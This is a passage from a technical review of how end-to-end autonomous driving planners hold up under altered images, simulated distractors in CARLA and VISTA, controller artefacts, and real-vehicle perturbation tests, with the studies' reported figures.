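The original planners lost 10.1, 7.9 and 5.8 per cent of their scores, but they didn't all fail in the same way. LTF left the road more often, with the share of its paths that stayed in the drivable area falling from 92.4 to 87.5 per cent. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, which accounts for roughly a third of the points it lost. In one restyled scene, its plan hardly moved the car. Slowing down makes sense when the new style is heavy snow but not when it is a sepia photograph, and the published averages don't separate these cases.

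The generator's prompt for heavy snow also includes reduced visibility and snow on the ground, which could cover lane markings. Wang and colleagues call the change in geometry negligible, but they don't measure it. Their results with the frozen encoder provide an indirect check.

### Frozen encoders and altered training images

A planner's encoder turns the image into the numbers the rest of the network uses. Training on driving data normally adjusts the encoder along with the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues replaced the encoder with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and froze it so that training on driving data could change only the layers after it. The drops shrank to 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7 per cent, although these planners were not trained on restyled images.

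This suggests that the restyled images still contained nearly everything the planners needed. If the generator had erased cars or moved kerbs in many scenes, the planners with the frozen encoder would have lost points too. The original planners therefore failed mostly because they depended on appearance. Something important may still have disappeared in a few scenes, since a few failures would barely change the average score.

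DINOv3 is also much larger than the encoders it replaced, so the table doesn't show that freezing it mattered. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of freezing separately by training LTF twice with a smaller DINOv3, once with the encoder frozen and once with its weights updated during driving training. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the restyled ones, the frozen version fell to 84.5, a drop of 2.2 per cent, and the updated version to 79.9, a drop of 7.5 per cent. Driving training had undone much of the robustness that came from general pretraining, as one would expect if the imitation loss rewards any cue that predicts the driver's action.

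The ordinary NAVSIM test did not reveal this. The adjusted version scored slightly higher on that test, at 86.8 against 86.4. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that scores on a harder NAVSIM test set vary by about one point between runs, so the lead may be due to chance. Even so, an engineer with only the ordinary test results would have had no reason to choose the frozen encoder.

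Domain randomisation, the other remedy in the table, trains the planner on many artificial visual styles so that it can't rely on any one of them. It reduced the drops to 3.8, 5.3 and 3.1 per cent on styles that weren't in the training data. For DiffusionDrive, that is only about a third of the loss.

One likely reason is that this kind of training transfers mainly to similar changes. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images and scored it with an earlier version of the same measure. The average drop under blur and dimming fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clean images. On motion blur, heavy image compression and noise, none of which were used in training, the drop shrank by 0.61 points, almost entirely because of better results on motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. A company that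 trains on synthetic rain and fog therefore shouldn't expect much protection against, for example, a reflection on a wet road.

A planner can stay robust without a frozen encoder. Fu and colleagues also adjusted a large vision-language model together with the planner, using altered images throughout that stage. The resulting model, DriveBase+, scored 91.27 on clean images and averaged 90.78 across five kinds of corruption, ahead of every other model in their comparison. Adjusting the vision-language model helped only when training included altered images. Together with the navdream result, this suggests that the harm comes from adjusting the encoder on ordinary recordings alone.

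But later training can undo some of the benefit. When Fu and colleagues trained a planner on altered images and then applied standard reinforcement learning, the planner lost part of its robustness. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after the last stage of training, since earlier good results may no longer hold.

A good score on clean images does not show that a model is robust. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, scored 89.48 on clean images but lost 7.18 points on average under blur and dimming. OneVL scored slightly lower on clean images, 88.93, but lost only 1.35 points. Synthetic snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models in the comparison.

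### When a steady score means the model isn't using the image

A planner that ignored its cameras would do very well on the tests so far, because changing the image would never change its plans. A small drop in performance is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model was using the image.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They gave the models clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, and entirely black images. Corruption sharply reduced the accuracy of human participants but barely changed that of most models. This stability was not evidence of robustness, because a model could be just as accurate with a black image. On multiple-choice questions about how another vehicle was moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0 per cent of the time with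 the clean image and 59.5 per cent with the black one.

The questions gave the vehicle's position in the picture, so a model could guess that a car in the middle of the front view was probably going straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "going ahead", and one version of it scored 50 per cent on both clean and black images. The largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0 per cent on clean images to 23.5 per cent on black ones. Its accuracy on clean images was almost the same as GPT-4o's, so the difference between the two models appeared only with black images.

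DriveBench also provides evidence on whether models detect degraded images. When the question mentioned the corruption, for instance by referring to a snowy day, several models' accuracy fell, and some answered that the image didn't allow a judgement. Without that hint they answered as usual. LLaVA-1.5 could often name the weather when asked directly, but its other answers didn't reflect it. So a developer can't assume that a car will slow down in fog just because its model can report the fog when asked. The models tested dated from 2024 or earlier and were answering questions, not driving. Newer ones may do much better, but the black-image check is simple enough to run on any of them.

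The same doubt applies to planned paths. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some planners hardly got worse on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, when researchers blanked the camera input. A car's recent speed and direction predict much of its path over the next three seconds.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) may have run into this problem. Its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, applies darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur to nuScenes at three levels of severity. It measures how far each planned path lies from the human driver's and how often it would hit something. UniAD, which doesn't use a language model, had a collision rate of 0.13 per cent on clean data, 0.59 in rain, 0.69 in snow and 1.18 with motion blur. OpenEMMA, which does use one, stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 per cent in every condition.

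Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based models are more robust, because their collision rates grow by a smaller factor. But OpenEMMA's plans hit something about as often on clean images as UniAD's did in rain. OpenEMMA also receives five seconds of past speed and steering curvature along with a single front image, so its plans may depend very little on the image. A run with black images could have shown whether this is the case.

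Liao and colleagues' own model gives clearer evidence because it also uses lidar and radar. In synthetic fog, its collision rate was 0.17 per cent, compared with 0.29 per cent for a camera-only version. In the darkness test, they left the lidar data intact because darkness doesn't affect lidar, but the collision rate still rose from 0.14 to 0.25 per cent. An extra sensor may hold the missing information, but the network must have learned to use it when the camera fails.

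### Adapting the model during the drive

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model as it meets new conditions, whereas frozen encoders and altered training images take effect before the car sets off. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts about one in ten thousand of a model's parameters after each frame, which takes around 20 milliseconds. Each update is meant to make the model's detections more confident and to bring its previous plan closer to the position the car actually reached. The method discards any update that moves the plan further from that position.

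Fang and colleagues measure success as the share of the damage that adaptation repairs. If $M$ is a measure such as the collision rate, the recovery is

$$\frac{M_{\text{corrupted}} - M_{\text{adapted}}}{M_{\text{corrupted}} - M_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For example, strong image noise raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent, and adaptation brought it down to 0.72, a recovery of about 35 per cent. The averages across six models were:

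| Condition | Recovery of path error | Recovery of collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |

On NAVSIM, where the model could adapt only once per scene, it recovered 9.3 per cent of the score it lost to noise. Most of the loss therefore remains in nearly every case.

The two columns also show that a path closer to the human driver's isn't necessarily much safer. When Fang and colleagues adapted UniAD using only the match with the car's position, the path error recovered by 20.2 per cent, but the collision rate got slightly worse. Adapting a model using confidence alone can make it more certain of a wrong detection.

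Another reason to be cautious about these figures is that a human drove the car in nuScenes, so the model learns from positions reached by good driving. A self-driving car would compare its plan with a position it reached by following that plan, so a bad plan would pass the check if the car followed it accurately. The method also needs to know where the car is. When severe errors in position and heading were added to motion blur, UniAD's path error didn't recover at all.

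### What an edited image leaves out

These tests are good at showing that a plan depends on appearance, but they are much weaker evidence of how a car would drive in real weather, partly because synthetic weather differs so much between tools. *RobustE2E* (2024), an early benchmark, applied 17 kinds of corruption to two end-to-end models and found noise and weather the most harmful. More recent studies disagree on which weather is worst, even for the same model. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that the planner SparseDrive had a collision rate of 0.36 per cent in synthetic fog and 0.30 per cent in snow. Fang and colleagues used another tool at its highest severity and measured 0.12 per cent in fog and 0.49 per cent in snow. Differences in scoring may explain some of this, but a claim that a model is robust to fog means little unless it names the tool that generated the fog.

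Simple tools mostly blend a layer over the whole picture. To simulate fog in camera images, Liao and colleagues used preset fog effects and grey masks of 10 to 50 per cent, whereas real fog hides distant objects far more than near ones. Image generators produce more convincing scenes but make their own errors. *RealWeather* (2026), which presents a weather generator for driving video, shows that glare in a real image can lead to unnatural rain or snow in the edited one, unless the generator has extra training to adapt it to real footage. If a planner fails on such an image, engineers can't tell whether it would fail in real rain or snow.

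Edited images also tend to change a scene's appearance and reduce visibility at the same time. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes a test that separates the two effects. The test places a patch of degradation over the nearest hazard, then moves the same patch to the far side of the frame, at the same height and severity. For each scene, it records whether the model's plan leads to a collision, both with and without the patch. If the patch causes collisions only when it covers the hazard, the model probably can't detect the hazard. If it causes as many on the other side of the frame, the model is reacting to the patch itself. Because the patch is an edit, even one that hides a pedestrian completely doesn't establish how often water or low sun would do the same to a particular camera.

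The heavy-rain instruction in navdream specifies slippery ground, but this changes only the image. The benchmark still scores the plan against a drive on the original surface. On wet tarmac the car would need longer to stop, so a speed that was right in the original scene may be too high. A planner would be rewarded for keeping that speed and would lose progress points for slowing down. It is therefore doubtful that the correct path stays the same in rain or snow, though the assumption is reasonable for a colour filter.

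Finally, these tests are open-loop, which is one reason their scores agree poorly with actual driving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their evaluation, and *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes NAVSIM as non-reactive. Fang and colleagues included a closed-loop check on ten simulated routes, where errors could build up. Strong image noise raised the number of routes with a collision from two to eight for one planner and from six to seven for another. With adaptation on, the first planner still had a collision on eight routes.

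## Simulated drives with one thing changed at a time

Closed-loop simulation shows what happens after a driving model makes a bad plan, which a recording can't. Engineers can also run the model down the same simulated street twice, with the same traffic, and change only one thing, such as a warning sign. If the model reliably passes the unchanged drive but fails the changed one, the change is the likely cause.

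### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Much of this work uses CARLA, a simulator that draws its streets with a game engine. Its most common benchmark for end-to-end models is *Bench2Drive*. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), who created it, objected that researchers mostly tested such models open-loop. The benchmark has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long and built around one dangerous situation. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), the models have already seen the test towns during training.

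Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for the driving score:

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}.$$

Here $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each infraction $j$ multiplies it by a penalty $p_{ij}$. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and then completes the route therefore scores 50. The success rate is stricter, because it counts only routes completed without an infraction. It is the better figure for a safety argument, although a badly judged stop at a junction lowers it as much as a collision does.

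### Fail2Drive: 100 pairs of routes

A model could do well on Bench2Drive by memorising CARLA's stock situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of routes averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair is an ordinary CARLA drive. The other has the same location and traffic but adds a change that CARLA doesn't normally include. The changes cover 17 new types of situation, such as roadworks with parts missing, animals crossing the road and a car ahead that brakes without brake lights. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data completed 95 per cent of the changed routes successfully, so the tasks are possible.

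The researchers ran each of seven learned models three times on every route. Six use cameras, and one of these, TransFuser++, also uses lidar. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of images.

| Model | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
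| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The average success rate fell from 63 to 48 per cent, and the average relative fall was 22.8 per cent. The driving score fell by only about 9 per cent, partly because a car that hits something and carries on keeps at least half its points. SimLingo was nearly nine points ahead of HiP-AD on the ordinary routes but slightly behind it on the changed ones, so the ordinary result was a poor guide to which model would perform better when it met something new.

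The losses varied greatly with the type of change. The table below shows the four strongest models' scores on the changed routes and how much they differ, in relative terms, from their scores on the ordinary routes. The score is the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), $2 \cdot DS \cdot SR / (DS + SR)$, which is zero if either is zero.

| What the changed route required | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
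|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop for something unfamiliar | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| Steer around something unfamiliar | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| Carry out an unfamiliar manoeuvre | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |
| Ignore something irrelevant | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |

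### Walls, missing cones and people in the lane

The models failed most dramatically when a wall stood across the whole road. In four of the five cases, the wall had a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four models scored about 100 on the same streets without the wall and 0 with it. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture.

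The fifth wall was plain brick, and the score of 0 for the whole group means that no model passed that one either, so the photograph alone doesn't explain the failures. TransFuser++ failed too, although a photograph doesn't change the distances its lidar measures. Part of the problem is that the task was new to the models. The car had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the wall, whereas every obstacle in the training data had a way past it. In another run, SimLingo reacted to a wall by trying to change lanes, and crashed.

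Gerstenecker and colleagues also blocked roads with trucks, vans and hay bales, which carried no misleading picture. PlanT's score fell by 69.5 per cent, even though it was given the objects' exact positions. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7 per cent. In one of its failures, it detected the vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed. Trucks are more familiar to these models than walls, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the photograph worsened the driving.

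SimLingo did particularly badly when a small group of pedestrians walked ahead of the car in its lane. It hit them in 87 per cent of runs, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. The models often slowed down but came too close, then hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo also describes its driving in words, and in these runs it often described following a car or cyclist that didn't exist. An engineer who relied on those descriptions would have believed the model was following traffic normally. SimLingo is of particular interest because researchers have published a safety case for it.

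Another test removed parts of a roadworks site. PlanT scored 100 at the complete site and 0 when the cones were removed, leaving only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 without the main sign, though it already failed at most complete sites. SimLingo fell from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ relied on the site's appearance in lidar data, since the camera-only SimLingo lost much less. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

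All four models also failed with large, clearly visible obstacles that CARLA doesn't normally place in the road, scoring between 11 and 23. In one example, TransFuser++'s lidar data clearly showed the obstacle, but the model didn't draw a box around it. Many of the objects came from the same library as CARLA's usual ones, so a strange drawing style probably didn't cause the failures. TransFuser++ also predicted the usual angle for a car parked at an odd one, but sometimes avoided the car anyway.

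PlanT's failures matter for modular systems too. PlanT always has a correct list of objects, so a better detector would not have prevented any of its failures.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) supports this with an experiment that swapped the inputs of two models. PLUTO, a planner that normally receives exact scene information, scored 64.7 with that information and 61.4 with features computed from camera images. VAD, a camera-based model, scored 44.3 with its usual input and 48.8 with exact scene information. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs of one model, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues put at roughly five points of driving score.

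Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes across 17 types of situation, so the result for each type comes from only about six pairs. Running each three times gives 18 drives, but the repeat runs use the same streets. A drop from 100 to 0 is still convincing, but a drop from 76 to 56 could easily change with six other routes.

### Changes the models handled well

The four models lost only 7.2 per cent on average when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. When animals replaced pedestrians, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to draw its box around an animal's legs, which suggests that it was relying on a person-like shape. In CARLA's standard version of the right-of-way situation, only emergency vehicles take the model's right of way. SimLingo and PlanT had more collisions when an ordinary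 car did so.

Snow, stickers and other coverings on stop signs had no effect on three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33 per cent of drives, up from 6 per cent. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. This is much less dangerous than driving past the signs.

Irrelevant objects caused the smallest losses, averaging 4.4 per cent across the four models. These tests put roadworks beside the road or in the opposite lane, crowds on the pavement, harmless objects near the car's path, and pictures of a child or a red light on advertisements and bus stops. HiP-AD scored slightly higher with the distractions than without them. The models' good result with crowds is surprising because recent versions of CARLA include pedestrians only when the situation involves them, so a model could easily have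 learned to brake whenever it detected one.

The main effect was hesitation. SimLingo and PlanT drove about 10 per cent slower on average, while the other models kept their speed. At roadworks beside the road, SimLingo slowed and prepared to move left but usually carried on. Only PlanT made full evasive manoeuvres, for those roadworks and for a mailbox on the centre line that didn't block its lane. PlanT receives no images, so a misleading appearance can't explain these manoeuvres. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the mailbox stood where CARLA would normally put a traffic cone.

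In CARLA, these models were far more likely to miss an unfamiliar hazard than to swerve for a harmless object, which is good evidence that they don't react to everything. Ignoring harmless objects and missing hazards could have the same cause. If a model usually keeps following its lane when it meets something new, it will drive past the advertisement correctly but will also hit the wall.

The driving score also leaves out some overreactions. Fail2Drive follows the Bench2Drive protocol, which reports slow driving separately, so a needless slowdown lowers the score only if it leads to an infraction. On a real road, the driver behind might not brake in time. The published averages also don't separate the printed child and red light from the roadworks and crowds, so they can't support a claim about pictures on billboards specifically.

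### Night, rain and city streets in VISTA

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied the weather and the time of day, which none of the 17 situations in Fail2Drive changes. They used VISTA, a simulator that reprojects recordings of real roads to show the view from the simulated car. They described each drive by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained small networks under one combination, usually a dry summer day on rural roads, and tested them with one, two or three factors changed. A drive lasted 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and counted as a success if the car reached the end without a crash or another failure that stopped the run.

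| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, and cars to animals | 22.3% |

Moving to a city and switching to night together reduced performance by 28.6 per cent, slightly less than either change alone. If the effects had added up, the drop would have been about 62 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make edges visible again at night.

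Their results for one network cast doubt on that explanation. It succeeded in 60.6 per cent of urban drives on a dry day, 84.8 per cent at night and 80.7 per cent in daytime rain. Darkness and rain are unlikely to make city driving that much easier, so the dry-day urban recordings may have come from harder streets. The researchers used the same routes for every network, but they don't describe matching the streets between conditions. Fail2Drive does match them, so its comparisons better isolate the effect of each change, although its images are less realistic.

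Other combinations appeared to reduce performance by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81 per cent. The first condition named is the one used for training, so this figure comes from networks trained on spring drives. In the study's comparison of training data, the spring network learned from only five recorded drives, against 14 for the main summer networks. The large drop may therefore reflect how little the network had learned as well as the combination of changes. Even so, the effects can't simply be added together, so an operator can't test rain and darkness separately and calculate the risk of a rainy night from the results.

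Pretrained features helped a great deal. Under changed conditions, a small transformer trained only on the driving recordings succeeded in 57.2 per cent of drives. With frozen features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large networks trained on general image collections, the average success rates were 84.0, 86.4 and 88.5 per cent. This agrees with the navdream result that freezing a general-purpose encoder protects a planner from changes in appearance, and extends it to closed-loop driving, although only over very short distances.

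The choice of training drives also affected success. Of two networks trained on five recorded drives each, the one trained in winter snow succeeded in 98 per cent of drives with one factor changed, compared with 65 per cent for the one trained in summer. When the researchers added rural night drives to the training data of a BLIP-2 network, its success on dry urban days rose from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. Average success fell from 57.2 to 49.2 per cent when a network received 16 past frames, which fits the earlier finding that past frames let a model copy the driver's previous action. But this network succeeded in only 61 per cent of drives even under its training conditions, so it may just have been badly trained.

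### The cost of a slower model

Pretrained features also make the network slower. The small transformer took about 17 milliseconds per decision. DINO increased this to about 40 milliseconds, CLIP to about 67 and BLIP-2 to 2,355. At 50 km/h, a car travels 33 metres during one BLIP-2 decision. The simulator presumably paused during each decision, since a network that slow could otherwise make only two or three decisions in an episode.

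*SWIFT* (2026), a paper on a driving model designed for quick reactions, tests the model in a simulator that keeps running while the model computes. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the model's driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000. At the longest delay, it successfully completed less than 1 per cent of routes. Longer delays also meant that the model made decisions less often, so these scores reflect both outdated information and less frequent steering. They still suggest that the BLIP-2 network would be unusable in a car at its measured speed, however well it performs in the dark. DINO and CLIP look much more practical.

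Delay is one of many disturbances a model can face once it runs in a vehicle. *Bench2Drive-Robust* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists among the benchmark's recent extensions, adds tests for disturbances of this kind. An operator would need to run such tests on the computer that will be in the car, because a larger encoder can improve the model's results in poor light but still make the car react too late.

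### When the controller does the steering

A driving model usually produces a path, and a separate controller turns it into steering and pedal commands. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the model's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the model's path and another towards the next target point on the route, and it uses the second if that angle is smaller or if the car is far off its intended direction. In some situations, it used the second angle in more than half of all frames.

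Suppose a model plans to steer 20 degrees to avoid an obstacle, while the route's target point lies almost straight ahead, at 2 degrees. The controller picks 2 degrees and the car hits the obstacle, although the model's plan was right. The same rule could also hide a mistake. If the model plans a needless swerve away from an advertisement, the controller keeps the car straight and the test records a success.

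The researchers turned this rule off on a set of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. They also tested a program that uses no sensors and drives at a constant 18 km/h towards the target points. With the default controller it scored 48.6, within five points of both models' original scores. Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking, but the benchmark is weak evidence that these two widely cited models can drive, because a program without sensors does almost as well on it.

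During training, the target point was usually about five metres ahead of the car, but in the test it was roughly ten times as far away and moved in jumps. With both the steering and the target points corrected, VAD rose to 59.3 and UniAD reached only 26.1. The benchmark's comfort score also depends mostly on how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models, so a car that stopped for a distractor and never moved again would get a very high comfort score.

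These findings may affect part of Fail2Drive, which used the Bench2Drive team's versions of TCP and UniAD. For the other five models, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran the original developers' evaluation code, which may use different controllers. Comparing paired routes removes only some of the error. The same controller drives both routes, but it can prevent a swerve that only the changed route requires.

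### Good plans on recordings, failed turns in simulation

Driving models do much worse in simulation than on recorded scenes, even in good weather. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 269 junction turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving data. On NAVSIM's recorded scenes, the four models with published scores planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns correctly. In closed loop, the six released models tested passed an average of 36 per cent of turns, even though the rules were more lenient. A replay of the human driver's path passed 88 to 100 per cent, depending on the simulator.

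Other traffic caused only about a tenth of the failures. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it. To find out why, the researchers started the car from eight slightly different positions before the same turn. A model often passed from some starts and failed from others, even though the car's heading ten metres before the junction was almost the same each time. The drives diverged inside the junction, where the car corrected a small heading error in some drives while the error grew in others.

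The researchers then created such errors on purpose. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it had passed before, depending on the model. This happened only when they turned the car to one side, and that side differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. When the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, usually by less than 2 degrees, about half of the failed turns succeeded. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed almost none.

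When Gao and colleagues held a wrong plan for half a second inside a junction, the car was left turned by 3 to 6 degrees and displaced by at most 10 centimetres, which was enough to make some turns fail. They didn't test rain or distractors, but a brief reaction to a reflection could have the same effect. An open-loop test might record that reaction only as a small change in a single plan.

The researchers trained the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, on human drives, which raised its success rate on turns in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent. Closed-loop training with DAgger, which trains the model on its own mistakes, then raised the rate to 76 per cent. This step also added a rule-based speed control, but that made little difference to turning.

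Adding deliberate pushes to the training data was less useful. The model became better at recovering from those pushes, but not at turning in general. The extra training had taught it to rely more on the supplied route as a shortcut. In one simulator, that route ran metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 turns in that simulator that the earlier model had driven well, the retrained model passed 2 with the inaccurate route and 11 with an accurate one.

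Wang, Jiang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about tests on recordings. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human's path didn't reliably predict the driving score on Bench2Drive. But NAVSIM's main score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, ranked eight models almost as Bench2Drive did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. (A value of 1 would mean an identical order.)

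Both findings can be true, because a recorded test can rank weak and strong models roughly correctly while greatly overstating how often any of them completes a turn. The eight models also covered a wide range, from 83.4 to 93.5 on NAVSIM, whereas four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested scored within about three points of one another on the newer version of NAVSIM. Some of the Bench2Drive scores in the comparison may also partly reflect the controller. A developer could reasonably use NAVSIM to discard poor models early, but a safety case needs the actual failure rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.

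### From the simulator to the road

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that testing many dangerous situations with real cars would be expensive, unsafe and often impossible. They also argue that because each changed route is paired with an unchanged one, the comparison measures the effect of the change whether or not the images look realistic. They don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. They consider robustness in CARLA necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness on the road.

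The argument about pairs is sound for the models tested. Unrealistic images can't explain why PlanT stopped avoiding roadworks when the cones were removed, because PlanT never receives images. But the cones were a reliable cue because CARLA builds its roadworks in much the same way every time. A company that trains on millions of real drives will have recordings of roadworks with missing cones, so its model may not learn the same shortcut, though it could learn others that nobody would find in CARLA.

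A model trained only on real roads might fail in CARLA because game graphics are new to it and still drive well outside, so it is also too strong to call success in a simulator necessary. Skills transfer poorly even between simulators. Gao and colleagues found that the five models whose developers had trained them or reported results on one of the three simulators passed 64 per cent of turns on that simulator and 36 per cent on the other two. Success in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a model will drive on real streets.

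A failure in simulation can be more useful because it gives engineers a specific test to repeat with the actual car. They can put a sign without cones on a closed track, or have dummies move along the lane and pause. If the car passes, the simulated failure is weaker evidence against it, at least in the conditions of the track.

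## Tests on real vehicles and with physical distractors

Tests with a real car include effects that recordings and simulators leave out or only approximate, such as the delay of the car's computers and the way water runs down its windscreen. These tests are slow and expensive, so most consist of a few runs on one street or track. A few runs can prove that a failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen.

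### A Volkswagen Passat with 72 disturbances

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied the same disturbances to recordings and to a moving car. They collected 41 disturbances for camera images, including noise, blur, snow and glare, and 31 for lidar data. They drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane.

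The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end model, a small network inspired by the 2016 design DAVE-2, with five layers that detect patterns in the image and three that turn them into a steering angle. It learned from 150 drives on the same street and did not control speed. The other, Autoware Mini, was a modular system that groups lidar points into boxes and plans a path around them.

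The tests had three stages. First, the researchers altered a 128-second recording and measured how much the network's steering changed. Next, they replayed recordings on the car's own computers to find out which disturbances could run in real time, meaning within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a lidar scan. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove, starting with the highest severity and trying a milder one only if the car failed.

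Five camera disturbances, including fog and falling rain, were too slow for the final stage, so the study has no result for the end-to-end model driving in either. Two of the detailed snow models for lidar took more than 20 seconds per scan. The researchers wrote simpler versions of several lidar weather effects so that they could be used on the road.

For the camera, the error on the recording was

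$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde o_i) - \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)^2,$$

where $o_i$ is an original frame, $\tilde o_i$ is its altered version and $\pi_\theta$ gives the steering-wheel angle in radians. The table lists some of the results. The errors are averages over the five severities, and the last column describes the drive at the highest one.

| Disturbance | Error on the recording | Drive at the highest severity |
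|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to set off |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Turned too little, about halfway along |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished |
| Histogram equalisation (a contrast change) | 0.65 | Finished, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too sharply |
| Snow | 0.21 | Finished |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |

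A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine detail but removes gradual changes in brightness. On the recording, it changed the steering by about 18 degrees at the wheel (the square root of 0.10, converted from radians), compared with about 51 degrees for raindrops. Yet the drive with the filter ended in a collision, while the drive with raindrops reached the end of the route.

One reason for such mismatches is that the error doesn't account for direction. Steering 18 degrees too far left in every frame gives the same error as alternating between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right, but on a street the constant error would take the car into a parked vehicle, while the alternating errors would largely cancel out. Where an error occurs also matters. Most camera failures occurred at the start, around the curves in the middle of the route and near its end, so a small error in those places could do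 more harm than a large one on a clear straight.

The high-pass result comes from a single drive, though, and the car finished at the next lower severity. Over all the camera disturbances, the error on the recording had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road, so it was somewhat informative. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that none of the five worst cases on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This is less striking because each disturbance and severity was driven only once, so every case either failed or didn't, and any list of the five worst on the road has to choose among many ties.

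### Brief gaps in the lidar detections

The modular system's results were similarly surprising. One type of noise left about 96 per cent of its detections intact on the recording, but the car failed at all three severities. Randomly removing lidar points made the system lose about a quarter of its detections, yet the car still finished at the highest severity.

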